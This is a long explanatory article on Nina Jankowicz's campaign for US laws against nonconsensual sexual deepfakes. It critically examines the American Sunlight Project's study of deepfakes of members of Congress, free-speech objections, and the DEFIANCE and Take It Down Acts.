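# Nina Jankowicz's advocacy for US laws against nonconsensual AI deepfakes

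## Who Nina Jankowicz is and why she wants a federal law

Nina Jankowicz is an American disinformation researcher who has urged Congress since 2023 to legislate against intimate deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sexual images or videos of real, identifiable people who did not consent to them. Some of these videos depict her. The debate now centers on two federal measures: the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let the people depicted sue, and the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that sets criminal penalties and requires platforms to remove images.

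Lawyers and campaigners often use a wider term, nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), for any sexual image shared without the depicted person's consent. It covers private photographs that a former partner posts online, as well as intimate deepfakes once somebody shares them.

Two kinds of software produce most nonconsensual deepfakes. A face-swap program learns a person's features from photographs or footage and renders them, frame by frame, onto the body of a performer in an existing video. A nudify app needs only one ordinary photograph, in which it replaces the clothing with a body that an image model predicts from the nude pictures in its training data. The student magazine 34th Street (2026) dates the first nudify apps to 2019. The word "deepfake" is slightly older. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, a policy report on synthetic intimate images, traces it to a Reddit moderator who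 set up a forum in 2017 for trading fake sexual videos of female celebrities. In November 2023, Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organization WITNESS, told a House subcommittee that consumer apps could do both face-swapping and nudifying (U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, 2024).

### A career in disinformation research

Jankowicz came to deepfakes from the study of foreign propaganda. According to *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* (2025), she managed democracy grants at the National Democratic Institute, advised in Ukraine as a Fulbright fellow in 2016 and 2017, and then spent four years at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Her first book, *How to Lose the Information War* (2020), is about Russian influence operations, and her second, *How to Be a Woman Online* (2022), is a handbook on surviving harassment. She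 published an op-ed on deepfakes and women in the Washington Post on March 25, 2021, before she discovered that she was a target herself.

In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security appointed Jankowicz to run its new Disinformation Governance Board, which was to coordinate the department's work on disinformation. Opponents called the board a "Ministry of Truth" and predicted she would censor Americans. Jankowicz replies that it had no operational authority, no budget and no full-time staff except her. The department paused the board within weeks, she resigned that May, and the department disbanded the board in August.

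Jankowicz now leads the American Sunlight Project (ASP), a Washington nonprofit that she co-founded in 2024. It researches disinformation and online harms, advocates for policy, and has counted intimate deepfakes of members of Congress. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chaired a 2025 hearing at which she testified, called it "a dark money group" because it does not name its donors, according to the transcript in the U.S. House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Censorship Industrial Complex* (2025).

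### The argument of 2023

In June 2023, a Google Alert for her name led Jankowicz to a deepfake pornography site that had tagged her in its videos. She wrote about it in the Atlantic on June 25 in "I Shouldn't Have to Accept Being in Deepfake Porn", and PBS News Hour interviewed her two days later for *Women face new sexual harassment with deepfake pornography* (2023). Together, the essay and the interview contain most of her case for legislation.

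Jankowicz's starting point is that a deepfake can do harm without fooling anyone. She told PBS News Hour that the videos of her were on a site devoted to deepfakes, not mixed in with real pornography. They were still meant to humiliate her by showing her in an intensely private situation. Gregory likewise told a U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing that with sexual deepfakes "real versus fake is often beside the point". Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, reports that a growing body of scholarship locates the central harm in nonconsensual creation and circulation.

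If this is right, the standard answers to synthetic media, such as watermarks, labels and detection software, do very little for a woman whose complaint is that the image exists and that strangers are looking at it. They tell viewers only that the image is fake. Jankowicz did not claim that belief is irrelevant, however. She also said that cruder edited videos are meant to cast doubt on a woman's integrity and fitness for office, and that damage presumably grows when people believe the video is real.

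Her own experience is modest evidence of how severe the harm is, as she acknowledged. She told PBS that the videos were "not even in the top 10 worst things" of her past year. In the Atlantic essay, she called herself "somewhat inured" to such abuse after years of studying it and emphasized the risk to other women, especially those in conservative or patriarchal settings, for whom a video could end a career or endanger a life. The law professor Spencer Overton (2023) describes a more severe case in *Testimony of Spencer Overton*. After the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub criticized India's prime minister, a fake sex video of her was shared more than 40,000 times, and she stopped writing. Strangers had also published her address and threatened her with rape and death, so it is impossible to know how much of her silence was due to the video alone.

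In her Atlantic essay, Jankowicz grants that the videos offer "cheap thrills" but argues that their deeper purpose is to shame and objectify women, "especially women who have the temerity to speak out". The targets she lists include politicians from both parties, among them Kamala Harris, Nancy Pelosi, Nikki Haley and Elise Stefanik, and entertainers such as Taylor Swift. Laura Barrón-López, who interviewed her for PBS, cited Jankowicz's research showing that one well-known site had a single video of Donald Trump and pages of videos of his wife and daughter.

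Deepfake pornography clearly targets women. Overton cites a 2023 report by the website Home Security Heroes, which found that pornography made up 98% of deepfake videos online and that 99% of the people in it were women. It counted 21,019 pornographic deepfake videos for 2023, up from 3,725 the year before. But the same report found that 94% of the people depicted were actresses, singers or social media influencers. These women are in public life, but few were probably chosen for speaking out about politics. Jankowicz herself told PBS that men built the tools either to demean women or for their own pleasure. The law professor Ari Waldman (2024) told Congress in March of that year that the makers' motives include money, feelings of rejection and the admiration of peers, and that he thought they share a refusal to see their victims as full and equal persons. His account seems more accurate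 than the idea of a common plan to silence women.

Deepfakes may still silence women, whatever their makers intend. Overton cites an American survey in which 41% of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid online harassment, compared with 33% of men the same age. Another study found that politically active women posted fewer tweets after online attacks. These studies measured harassment in general and did not isolate the effect of deepfakes. Uncertainty about makers' motives may matter less if the law does not depend on motive. Overton told the subcommittee that a good bill should avoid overly burdensome intent requirements. If a plaintiff had to prove that the maker intended to humiliate, a maker who claimed to have acted for fun would have a defense.

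The last part of Jankowicz's case, about redress, explains why she wants Congress in particular to act. She said on PBS that a patchwork of state laws could hold distributors to account only if the victim could identify them, which is very difficult. A victim might be able to sue a maker who lived in her state, but if he lived in another state or abroad, "you really don't have any recourse". That slightly overstates the problem, since an American court can sometimes hear a claim against an outsider who aimed his conduct at a resident. Nancy Mace, who chaired the November 2023 hearing, pointed out that an existing federal right to sue over intimate images also left a gap, because it covered real images but not deepfakes.

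The obstacles Jankowicz described on PBS face anyone in a video, famous or not. She did not claim that private citizens have the least redress. Her remark about women in conservative settings concerns how badly a video could hurt them, not whether they can get into court. In libel law, private people have an advantage over public officials, who must meet a higher standard.

A federal law would help with only some of the problems Jankowicz named. It would set one rule across state lines, but it would not identify anonymous deepfake makers and would have limited reach over foreign ones. Foreign makers may face no law at home either. UN Women's *When justice fails* notes that in many countries sexual deepfakes fall into legal grey areas. In the Atlantic, Jankowicz had modest expectations, backing legislation that would give victims "somewhat easier recourse". Neither the DEFIANCE Act nor the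 Take It Down Act existed yet, so her 2023 writing supports federal action in general and does not endorse either text.

### Are the images protected expression?

Jankowicz had read the forums of the men who make these videos. She told PBS News Hour that they guarded their own privacy closely while insisting that anyone whose image is public is fair material for what they called art. She disagreed, saying it is not art "to put somebody in an image that they have not consented to", least of all in her most private moments.

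Thomas Knapp, a libertarian writer, replied to the Atlantic essay in the Garrison Center's *Deepfake Porn is Creepy, Disgusting … and Speech/Expression*. He finds the videos disgusting and thinks Jankowicz has good reason to be upset, but he considers them fiction that deserves the same protection as any other. He argues that the videos show only a photograph of Jankowicz, an official government portrait in the public domain, and that truly nonconsensual pornography would mean forcing someone to perform on camera. He compares the videos to *Primary Colors*, the 1996 novel with thinly disguised versions of Bill and Hillary Clinton. Daria Carter-Clark, a librarian, believed she was the basis for a character who has a fling with the candidate. She sued for libel and lost. Knapp concludes that where there is no coercion or violence, the only legitimate remedy is persuasion.

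The lack of consent alone does not answer his objection. Cartoonists and unauthorized biographers do not ask permission either, and bad art gets the same constitutional protection as good art. At the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly gave the example of a caricaturist who uses AI to draw a politician as the emperor with no clothes. The politician is identifiable, naked and unwilling, but the picture is plainly political satire. Overton agreed that the law had to be careful with satire and parody, but thought that a clearly pornographic image of the same politician would cross the line. A ban therefore needs criteria beyond nudity and lack of consent.

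Knapp's particular arguments are weaker than his general one. Public-domain status means that nobody holds copyright in the portrait, but it does not settle what others may do with the sitter's likeness. In the *Primary Colors* case, the New York courts rejected Carter-Clark's claim because she and the character resembled each other only superficially. They did not hold that calling a book fiction defeats every claim. The case is therefore an awkward precedent for Knapp, since an intimate deepfake shows the actual person's face. Taken literally, his standard of coercion or violence would also protect a man who posts authentic sexual photographs of a former girlfriend, and the supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois have upheld statutes against doing so.

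Part of the objection still stands, though. Those rulings relied heavily on privacy, and a synthetic image reveals no private fact about the body of the person in it. A legislature that accepts Jankowicz's account of the harm also cannot base a law on deception. Defamation and fraud are familiar exceptions to free speech protection, but both depend on someone being misled, and she argues that a fake injures even when it is openly labeled. She thereby describes the problem more accurately but gives up the easiest legal theory for addressing it. That leaves a claim about dignity and control over one's own sexual likeness, which courts have less experience with.

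### What Jankowicz has and has not told Congress

Jankowicz's experience entered the congressional record on November 8, 2023, when Overton, the Democratic minority's witness at the House deepfake hearing, read part of the Atlantic essay aloud. He told members that at least three synthetic videos appeared to show her in sex acts. His written testimony quotes more of the essay, though it misdates her appointment to the Disinformation Governance Board to 2021. Overton then called such videos an anti-democratic form of harassment. Jankowicz had made a similar point on PBS, where she said the issue affects women's political participation.

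The bill discussed that day was Representative Joe Morelle's Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act. Gabby Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, writes that it offers a right to sue and possible criminal penalties against people who create and distribute the images. Overton called it a good start.

On April 1, 2025, less than two months before the Take It Down Act became law, Jankowicz testified in person before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. The hearing concerned allegations that the State Department had helped to censor Americans. In her written statement, she rejected those allegations, defended disinformation research and described Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence campaigns. She did not mention intimate deepfakes in that statement or in her spoken opening, and there is no known later testimony by her on the subject.

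When asked at the 2025 hearing how moderation differs from censorship, Jankowicz answered that platforms are private and may enforce their terms of service as they see fit, according to the U.S. House Committee on Foreign Affairs transcript. That argument supports a company's choice to take an image down, but a federal law requiring removal needs a separate defense.

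## The study of deepfakes of members of Congress

In 2023 Jankowicz argued from her own experience and other people's figures. On December 11, 2024, ASP published its own figures in a study she co-wrote. Its researchers searched eleven deepfake pornography sites for the names of sitting members of Congress and found 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 women and one man.

### What ASP counted

The researchers found the sites by searching Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn" and "deepfake congress", according to USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024). They built a custom search engine covering the eleven sites. They then searched for each member's name in quotation marks, including formal names, abbreviations and nicknames, and recorded the number of hits. The totals reflect what was on the sites in early November 2024.

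A hit shows only that a name appears on a page, so the number of hits is not the number of images or videos. One video can produce several hits if the name appears on the video's own page, in a list of tags and on a second site where somebody has reposted it. A single hit can also be a page with a whole gallery. The American Sunlight Project's press release, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, blurs this distinction. Its subtitle refers to "Tens of Thousands of Pieces of Deepfake Sexual Abuse", but the text gives 35,239 as a number of mentions. Adriana Stephan's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* later described the finding as tens of thousands of sexualized deepfakes.

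*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites earlier research that counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites until it closed in 2025. If every mention in the ASP study were a separate video, there would be nearly three-quarters as many videos of 26 legislators as there were posts on that site. This is possible, since ASP searched eleven sites and the volume was growing fast, but it is very unlikely. The average of about 1,355 mentions per member is also not very informative, because a few famous members could account for most of the total.

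Name searches are also imprecise, so the true number of members with deepfakes could be higher or lower than 26. The researchers acknowledged that a common name could inflate a count or point to somebody else, and that putting names in quotation marks reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. The search also could not find fakes uploaded without the member's name or fakes that never reached these sites. Stephan describes an Australian case in which someone made sexual deepfakes of at least 16 fellow civil servants, and police found no evidence that the images had ever left the maker's phone.

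### Where "70 times" might come from

ASP's best-known claim is that women in Congress were 70 times more likely than men to appear on the sites. But the rates Jankowicz gave in its press release, nearly one in six women and one in 386 men, make the ratio about 64. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, a story by the newsroom The 19th, to which ASP had given the study exclusively, gives a more exact figure for women of nearly 16%, which lowers the ratio to about 62.

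The odds ratio is closer to 70. Odds are the number of people found divided by the number not found, rather than by the whole group.

| Calculation | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, using "one in six" | 1/6, or 16.7% | 1/386, or 0.26% | about 64 |
| Probability, using 16% | 16% | 0.26% | about 62 |
| Odds, using 16% | 16/84, or 0.190 | 1/385, or 0.0026 | about 73 |

ASP did not explain its "70 times more likely" figure in its press release. The figure may be an odds ratio, perhaps from a regression that adjusted for age and other traits. If so, it somewhat overstates the difference in probability.

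A bigger weakness is that the ratio of 70 depends on a single man. If the search had found two men, the ratio would have been half as large, and if it had found none, the ratio would have been infinite. Treating Congress as a sample gives a conventional 95% interval of roughly 8 to 450 for the ratio of probabilities. The figure of 70 is therefore not secure, but even a ratio of 8 is a large disparity, so the finding that women are the main targets is secure unless the name matching failed very unevenly.

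The American Sunlight Project (ASP) found no significant relationship with party or state and concluded that the attacks were "indiscriminate except for their focus on gender". That conclusion is too strong, because with 26 people divided among two parties and up to 50 states, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also found that older members were slightly less likely to appear in deepfakes. Jankowicz told The 19th that the risk was particularly great for women of color, but ASP's release includes no result for ethnicity, although the researchers had recorded it.

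In the same release, Jankowicz called the deepfakes "a direct assault on women in leadership and democracy itself", but a count of names cannot show why anyone made the videos. She also said members were targets "simply because they are in the public eye". This is plausible, but the study cannot test it because everyone in it was in the public eye. Stephan offers more direct evidence of political motives. Of the 100 cases from 14 countries in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, at least 42 occurred during campaigns or at other critical political moments. However, Stephan relied on English-language reports, and journalists are probably more likely to notice a fake that surfaces just before an election.

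### The removals and the argument about privilege

ASP withheld the members' names to avoid encouraging searches, but it alerted all of their offices. In less than 48 hours, the content depicting 14 members was gone. For another nine, all or most of it was gone, but traces remained on landing pages or in search results, according to The Hill's *Dozens of lawmakers victims of sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). Presumably, little or nothing changed for the other three. Some pages also remained in Google's index, and nothing stopped users from uploading the videos again.

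The researchers could not explain the removals. They wrote that the timing "may be coincidental" and mentioned cease-and-desist letters and copyright claims as possible causes. Coincidence seems unlikely for 23 of 26 members, although a general clear-out by the sites would look the same to anyone tracking only these names. The removals also suggest that most of the matched videos did depict the members, since a letter from a congressional office would give a site little reason to delete videos of someone else with the same name.

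ASP argued that people without the resources of a member of Congress "would be highly unlikely to achieve this rapid response" if they asked for removal themselves. This is probably true, but the study did not test it, because it had no comparison group of private citizens. A test would compare requests from both groups to the same sites over the same weeks. It would also need to establish what the congressional offices did. A wealthy private citizen might do equally well if lawyers' letters brought the videos down, but money would not help much if the site owners were afraid of attention from Congress.

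Other sources give some support to ASP's inference. Stephan describes Sabrina Javellana, a city commissioner in Florida, who was the target of many sexual deepfakes and could not afford a lawyer to pursue each perpetrator. She decided not to run again, though she was confident she would win. From November 2024 to September 2025, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sites that host sexual deepfakes and saw no evidence of takedowns on any of them. This suggests that quick removal is exceptional, but it doesn't show how those sites would respond to a request from a senator.

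Jankowicz also said in the release that "the vast majority of targets" were private citizens and even minors. Most of the people in the videos counted by the 2023 Home Security Heroes report were entertainers or influencers, which seems to contradict her, but public sites favor famous people. One of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied accepts deepfakes only of people who meet a test of notoriety, while a fake nude of a classmate may never leave a group chat. Her claim could well be right, but neither ASP's search nor the earlier count could confirm it.

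### Using the findings to press Congress

When the study came out, the 118th Congress had only a few weeks left. The Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act in July and the Take It Down Act the week before, so only the House still had to pass them. ASP urged lawmakers to pass the pending deepfake bills before the session ended. Jankowicz told The 19th that it would be "a dereliction of duty" to let the session end without passing at least one of the two. Having supported federal action in general in 2023, she was now backing specific bills, though she did not say which she preferred.

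Jankowicz hoped that members would be "pushed into action" once they saw that deepfakes affected their own colleagues as well as other American women. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the DEFIANCE Act in the House, had already spoken about sexual deepfakes of herself. But the removals could have had the opposite effect on other members, because a legislator whose images are taken down within two days without a new law has less personal reason to want one.

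Neither bill became law before the session ended. The next Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. There is no direct evidence that the study changed any votes.

The 19th's reporter also argues that deepfakes of legislators threaten national security by creating conditions for "blackmail and geopolitical concessions". The reporter does not attribute this argument to Jankowicz or to ASP, whose press release does not mention blackmail. Months earlier, in a statement for a House hearing in March 2024, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against intimate-image abuse, had similarly warned that digital forgeries facilitate blackmail and extortion and threaten national security (CCRI, 2024). The statement covered forgeries in general, including fake audio and fabricated footage of protests.

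ASP's findings give this argument little support, because blackmail relies on a threat to release something and the videos ASP counted were already public. A politician could still fear a new and more convincing fake, even one she could prove false, if Jankowicz is right that such videos humiliate without deceiving anyone. But neither The 19th nor CCRI cites a case of a legislator being blackmailed this way. The cases of suspected state involvement described in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* are public smears. In one, a Reddit account with suspected links to Russia's Internet Research Agency posted a fake sex video of Hillary Clinton before the 2016 election. The video later drew 250,000 views on an American pornography site.

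### Do bans deter deepfakes of legislators?

Politicians outside the United States face the same abuse. The Star's *‘Form of violence’* (2025) cites a Channel 4 investigation that found more than 30 British women politicians on one deepfake site. In 2026 Benjamin Shultz, ASP's lead researcher, extended the search to roughly 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies, using a custom search engine to check about two dozen domains. He reports preliminary results in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a post for the European Digital Media Observatory. Dozens of names appeared, and gender was by far the strongest predictor of whether a name did. Age predicted little, unlike in the study of Congress.

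Legislators in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes were "meaningfully less likely to appear". In a signed post, Shultz takes this as a sign that a clear prohibition can deter, but later calls the effect mild. Neither ASP nor Jankowicz has published this interpretation as theirs. Advocates can use it to argue that a US federal law would prevent deepfakes as well as punish their makers.

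The correlation is weak evidence for that. The study covers about 2,200 people, but laws differ by country, so it compares laws across only eight countries. Those with bans may also differ from the rest in language, in how famous their politicians are internationally, or in how well the chosen domains cover them, and any of these differences could produce the pattern. These alternatives are hard to check because the post does not name the eight countries or give the size of the difference.

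A law could also reduce the count without deterring anyone if it helps victims get videos removed before the search. This would still be a benefit of the law, but a different one from deterrence. Deterrence also requires makers to fear the law, and those abroad may not fear a ban in the legislator's country. Shultz concedes that custom search engines cannot yield a reasonable estimate of the problem's scale until platforms and web hosts cooperate. According to the post, full findings would be published in an academic format at the end of 2026, but no fuller version had appeared by early December.

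A better test would follow the same sites before and after a law changes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this for the House's passage of the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and the closure of MrDeepfakes about a week later. On each of the three sites they studied, they used activity in other pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate on every site. They conclude that users knew about the law but that it did not deter them.

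Their result is evidence against a strong and immediate deterrent effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one. When MrDeepfakes closed, its users looked for other sites, so activity could have risen on these three while falling overall. On one site, the increase began before either event.

South Korea's experience is more hopeful, but the evidence is thinner. In September 2024 its National Assembly raised maximum sentences to seven years and made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes. Kim Nam-hee, a member of the assembly, told the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) that the reforms had contributed to a measurable decline in circulation. The IPU's *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) gives no figures for the decline and notes that domestic law has limits when the material is hosted abroad. Even if Kim is right, the result may not carry over to an American law aimed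 at people who publish the images, because South Korea also punishes viewers.

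## The right to sue under the DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act (the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act) would let a person depicted in an intimate deepfake sue for damages or a court order, whereas South Korea's reforms depend on police and prosecutors. The bill amends a statute that already gives people a similar right when someone shares real intimate images of them.

### The gap in existing law

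That statute took effect in October 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022), it was the first federal law against sharing private intimate images of both adults and children without authorization. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a plaintiff must show that the defendant disclosed her image and either knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees.

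The statute does not mention synthetic images. It protects someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" in a picture that shows, for example, the genitals of an identifiable individual. The victim of a face-swap could argue that her face is part of her body. The defendant would reply that the genitals belong to the performer whose body was used or, if he used a nudify app, to no real person.

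Senator Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who leads the bill in the Senate, said that current laws do not apply to deepfakes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Applauds Senate Passage Of His Bipartisan Bill*. The digital rights group Fight for the Future (2024) said more narrowly that the law "doesn't specifically allow" suits over AI-generated images. The narrower claim is safer and still justifies an amendment, since few victims will pay a lawyer to find out whether the statute covers them. The 2022 law also applies only to disclosure, so it would not cover someone who made a deepfake but never shared it.

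### What the bill would change

The version that the Senate passed in January 2026, U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, adds a new category, the "intimate digital forgery". An image qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It falsely represents an identifiable person, or the conduct or content that makes the image intimate.
- Somebody created it with software, AI or other technological means, which includes altering a real picture.
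- A reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell it from an authentic image.

The bill applies even if a label or the setting reveals that the image is fake. This fits Jankowicz's view that a deepfake can do harm without fooling anyone. The third condition fits her view less well, because it excludes obviously crude fakes, however humiliating they are. But it also excludes most caricature, which partly answers the free-speech objection.

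A plaintiff could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed a forgery, knowingly produced or possessed one with intent to disclose it, or knowingly solicited and received one. She would have to show that she did not consent and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it. She could also sue someone who knowingly made a forgery without meaning to share it, but only if he knew or recklessly disregarded that making it harmed her or was reasonably likely to. She would not have to prove that he meant to humiliate her.

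The bill also expands what a court can award:

| | 2022 law | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed damages | $150,000 | $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment |
| Alternative to the fixed sum | Actual damages | Actual damages, including the defendant's profits |
| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | At the court's discretion |
| Injunctions | Stop displaying or disclosing the image | Also delete or destroy it |
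| Privacy | Pseudonym | Pseudonym, redacted or sealed filings, images kept in the court's custody |
| Time limit | None in the statute itself | Ten years from discovery or from the plaintiff's 18th birthday, whichever is later |

The $250,000 applies if the defendant's conduct was related to his own actual or attempted assault, stalking or harassment of the plaintiff, or directly caused anyone else to do these things. A man who posted a fake with a woman's address could therefore owe the higher sum if the post led a stranger to stalk her. The bill does not define harassment, and plaintiffs would probably claim the higher sum often. A judge "may" order each of the privacy protections in the table but does not have to.

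Exceptions in the 2022 law would also apply to forgeries. One covers good-faith disclosures to the police or in legal proceedings. Another covers any "matter of public concern or public interest". This could affect the women ASP counted, because a defendant might argue that a fake of a senator qualifies. A court would probably reject that argument for plain pornography, but the wording does not rule it out.

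### A hypothetical case

Suppose the bill has become law, and a teacher in Ohio learns from a colleague that someone has posted a realistic nude image of her on a forum, under a username she does not recognize. The ten-year period for suing begins when she learns of the image. She saves the page, and her lawyer files a complaint in federal court against an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the judge to let the teacher use a pseudonym too.

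The lawyer then gets permission to subpoena the forum for the account's IP address, which belongs to an internet provider. In response to a second subpoena, the provider identifies a former boyfriend, and the teacher amends her complaint to name him.

She can now ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case ends. She must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that this harm outweighs any harm the order would cause the defendant, and that the order is in the public interest. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana applied this test in a case under the 2022 law and found that the plaintiff was likely to succeed. The defendant had cross-examined her but offered no evidence of his own.

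Before trial, the teacher's lawyer obtains the ex-boyfriend's records and finds her vacation photograph and a receipt from a nudify app. He says he assumed she would find it funny. She had cut off contact with him months earlier, so the court finds that he at least recklessly disregarded her lack of consent. She has lost no wages and would find it hard to put a dollar value on her distress, so she chooses the fixed damages of $150,000. If he had made the image as part of harassment, she could have claimed $250,000. The court also awards her legal fees and orders him to delete the image. But the order does not bind strangers who have already copied the image, and she still has to collect the money.

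### How far Jankowicz and ASP backed the bill

Neither Jankowicz nor the American Sunlight Project (ASP) is known to have endorsed the DEFIANCE Act by name. ASP's December 2024 appeal referred to "a suite of bills" without listing them. In the same release, Jankowicz said that women like her deserve "a path to justice", which could mean either a right to sue or criminal prosecution.

Jankowicz came closest to an endorsement when she called on Congress, in the story that The Markup carried, to pass at least one of the two bills. She clearly favored both, but her words do not show that she considered a right to sue necessary if Congress created criminal penalties.

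Jankowicz used her own case to explain why she wanted more than removal. She said that videos keep spreading even if a woman pursues a copyright claim against the original poster, and that the people who create or amplify them face no consequences. The DEFIANCE Act would address the lack of consequences by making creators and reposters liable. It might not help much with the videos she found in 2023. Courts generally presume that a new liability does not apply to past conduct, and the bill has no clause overriding that presumption, so she would probably need to sue over something a defendant did after it became law.

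ASP is also absent from the main lists of supporters. On December 5, 2024, six days before ASP released its study, Encode (2024), an AI policy group, and 33 other organizations wrote to House leaders asking them to pass both bills. ASP did not sign the letter, and it is not among the endorsers listed in the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024) or, later, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*. These absences do not suggest opposition, since sponsors' lists are often incomplete and ASP, founded in 2024, may not have been asked.

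### Would lawsuits work?

A victim has to find the maker of a deepfake before she can sue him. Kennedy Aikey, in a University of Cincinnati Law Review article supporting the bill, warns that subpoenas may not identify a maker who used public Wi-Fi or an overseas connection. The victim would have to pay for the search without knowing whether it would succeed. Aikey proposes that AI image generators embed a hidden identifier linked to the user's account, which a court could order the company to reveal, and that the most powerful tools verify their users' identities. Either measure would help with commercial services but do little about software that people run on their own computers. Verification would also require many innocent users to give up their anonymity.

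Victims face a similar problem when the maker of a deepfake lives abroad. An American court may lack jurisdiction over him, and even if it rules against him, his country's courts may not enforce the judgment.

Many people who make deepfakes are easy to identify but have no money. Aikey cites a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which one in eight teenagers knew someone targeted with deepfake nudes. The maker is often a classmate. A 16-year-old is unlikely to have $150,000, and the bill sets no lower amount for minors. Some people will think that sum excessive for a child, and a victim's family may be unable to collect it. The bill would be most useful against an adult with assets whom the victim can identify, such as a former partner, a colleague or the owner of a profitable website.

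This also limits the value of the provision on legal fees. A lawyer may take a case without upfront payment if a losing defendant will cover the fees, but not if the defendant is anonymous or unable to pay. The Florida commissioner who could not afford to pursue each of her many perpetrators would have a stronger claim under the bill, but she might still struggle to find a lawyer to sue most of them.

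A lawsuit can also expose the victim again. The judge, the lawyers and perhaps a jury have to see the image, and the defendant can question her about it, as happened to the plaintiff in Louisiana. Sealed filings and a pseudonym keep her name from the public, but a defendant who knows her will still know who is suing him.

#### The question of platforms

The bill is aimed at individuals. The Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* reports that it would create no liability for the platforms where people share deepfakes. Axios (2024) reported that some observers wanted a more targeted way to hold platforms accountable. But Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argued in June 2024 that an earlier version was so broad that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits, according to Semblen's tracker of members' positions, *The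 DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*.

The current text does not explicitly exempt platforms, but it leaves other federal law intact, including Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Lummis's concern therefore seems overstated for ordinary hosting. The outcome is less clear for a company whose own AI model generated the image, since Section 230 may not protect content that a company helps to create. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the company acted "knowingly", which would be hard if the process was automatic.

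The bill's focus on individuals has won over groups that usually resist internet regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organization, supports the DEFIANCE Act but not the Take It Down Act, according to Axios (2025). Because the DEFIANCE Act creates no new liability for platforms, it gives them no new reason to delete lawful posts as a precaution. Endorsements from technology companies are less impressive for the same reason. OpenAI has backed the bill, but it gives up little by supporting lawsuits against other people.

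#### What supporters say in reply

Supporters make three main arguments, all in the coalition letter that Encode organized. The first is deterrence. Dawn Hawkins, who heads the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, said in Ocasio-Cortez's 2024 release that the law "will surely stop many abusers". Neither Hawkins nor the letter offers evidence for this. The study that found no visible deterrent effect when the House passed the Take It Down Act is discouraging, but it followed users of specialist sites, who are mostly anonymous. A classmate or ex-boyfriend whom the victim can identify has more to fear from a lawsuit.

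The signatories also argued that the bill would make clear that the practice has victims, and so help set a social norm against it before it spreads further. This seems plausible, particularly for teenagers who treat a nudify app as a joke, but a criminal law can do the same, and the United States now has one.

The argument about victims' agency is the strongest because it does not depend on deterring anyone. A prosecutor can decline a case, but a plaintiff decides for herself whether to sue, what to ask for and when to settle. She also needs to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. In *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez contrasted the Take It Down Act, which provided removal, with the DEFIANCE Act, which would provide "recourse and restitution". The practical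 limits mean that fewer women would benefit, but they are not a reason to deny the option to those who could use it.

### Two Senate votes and none in the House

Durbin and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate on January 30, 2024, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House that March. The Senate passed it unanimously on July 23. According to the Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *Tell Congress to pass The DEFIANCE Act*, the House never voted, and the bill died when the session ended on January 3, 2025.

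The sponsors reintroduced the bill on May 21, 2025, two days after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. Omny Miranda Martone, whose Sexual Violence Prevention Association helped write the bill, told Axios that it would probably pass the Senate "very quickly" and the House a few months later. The Senate took almost eight months, passing the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, amid an uproar over sexual images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026).

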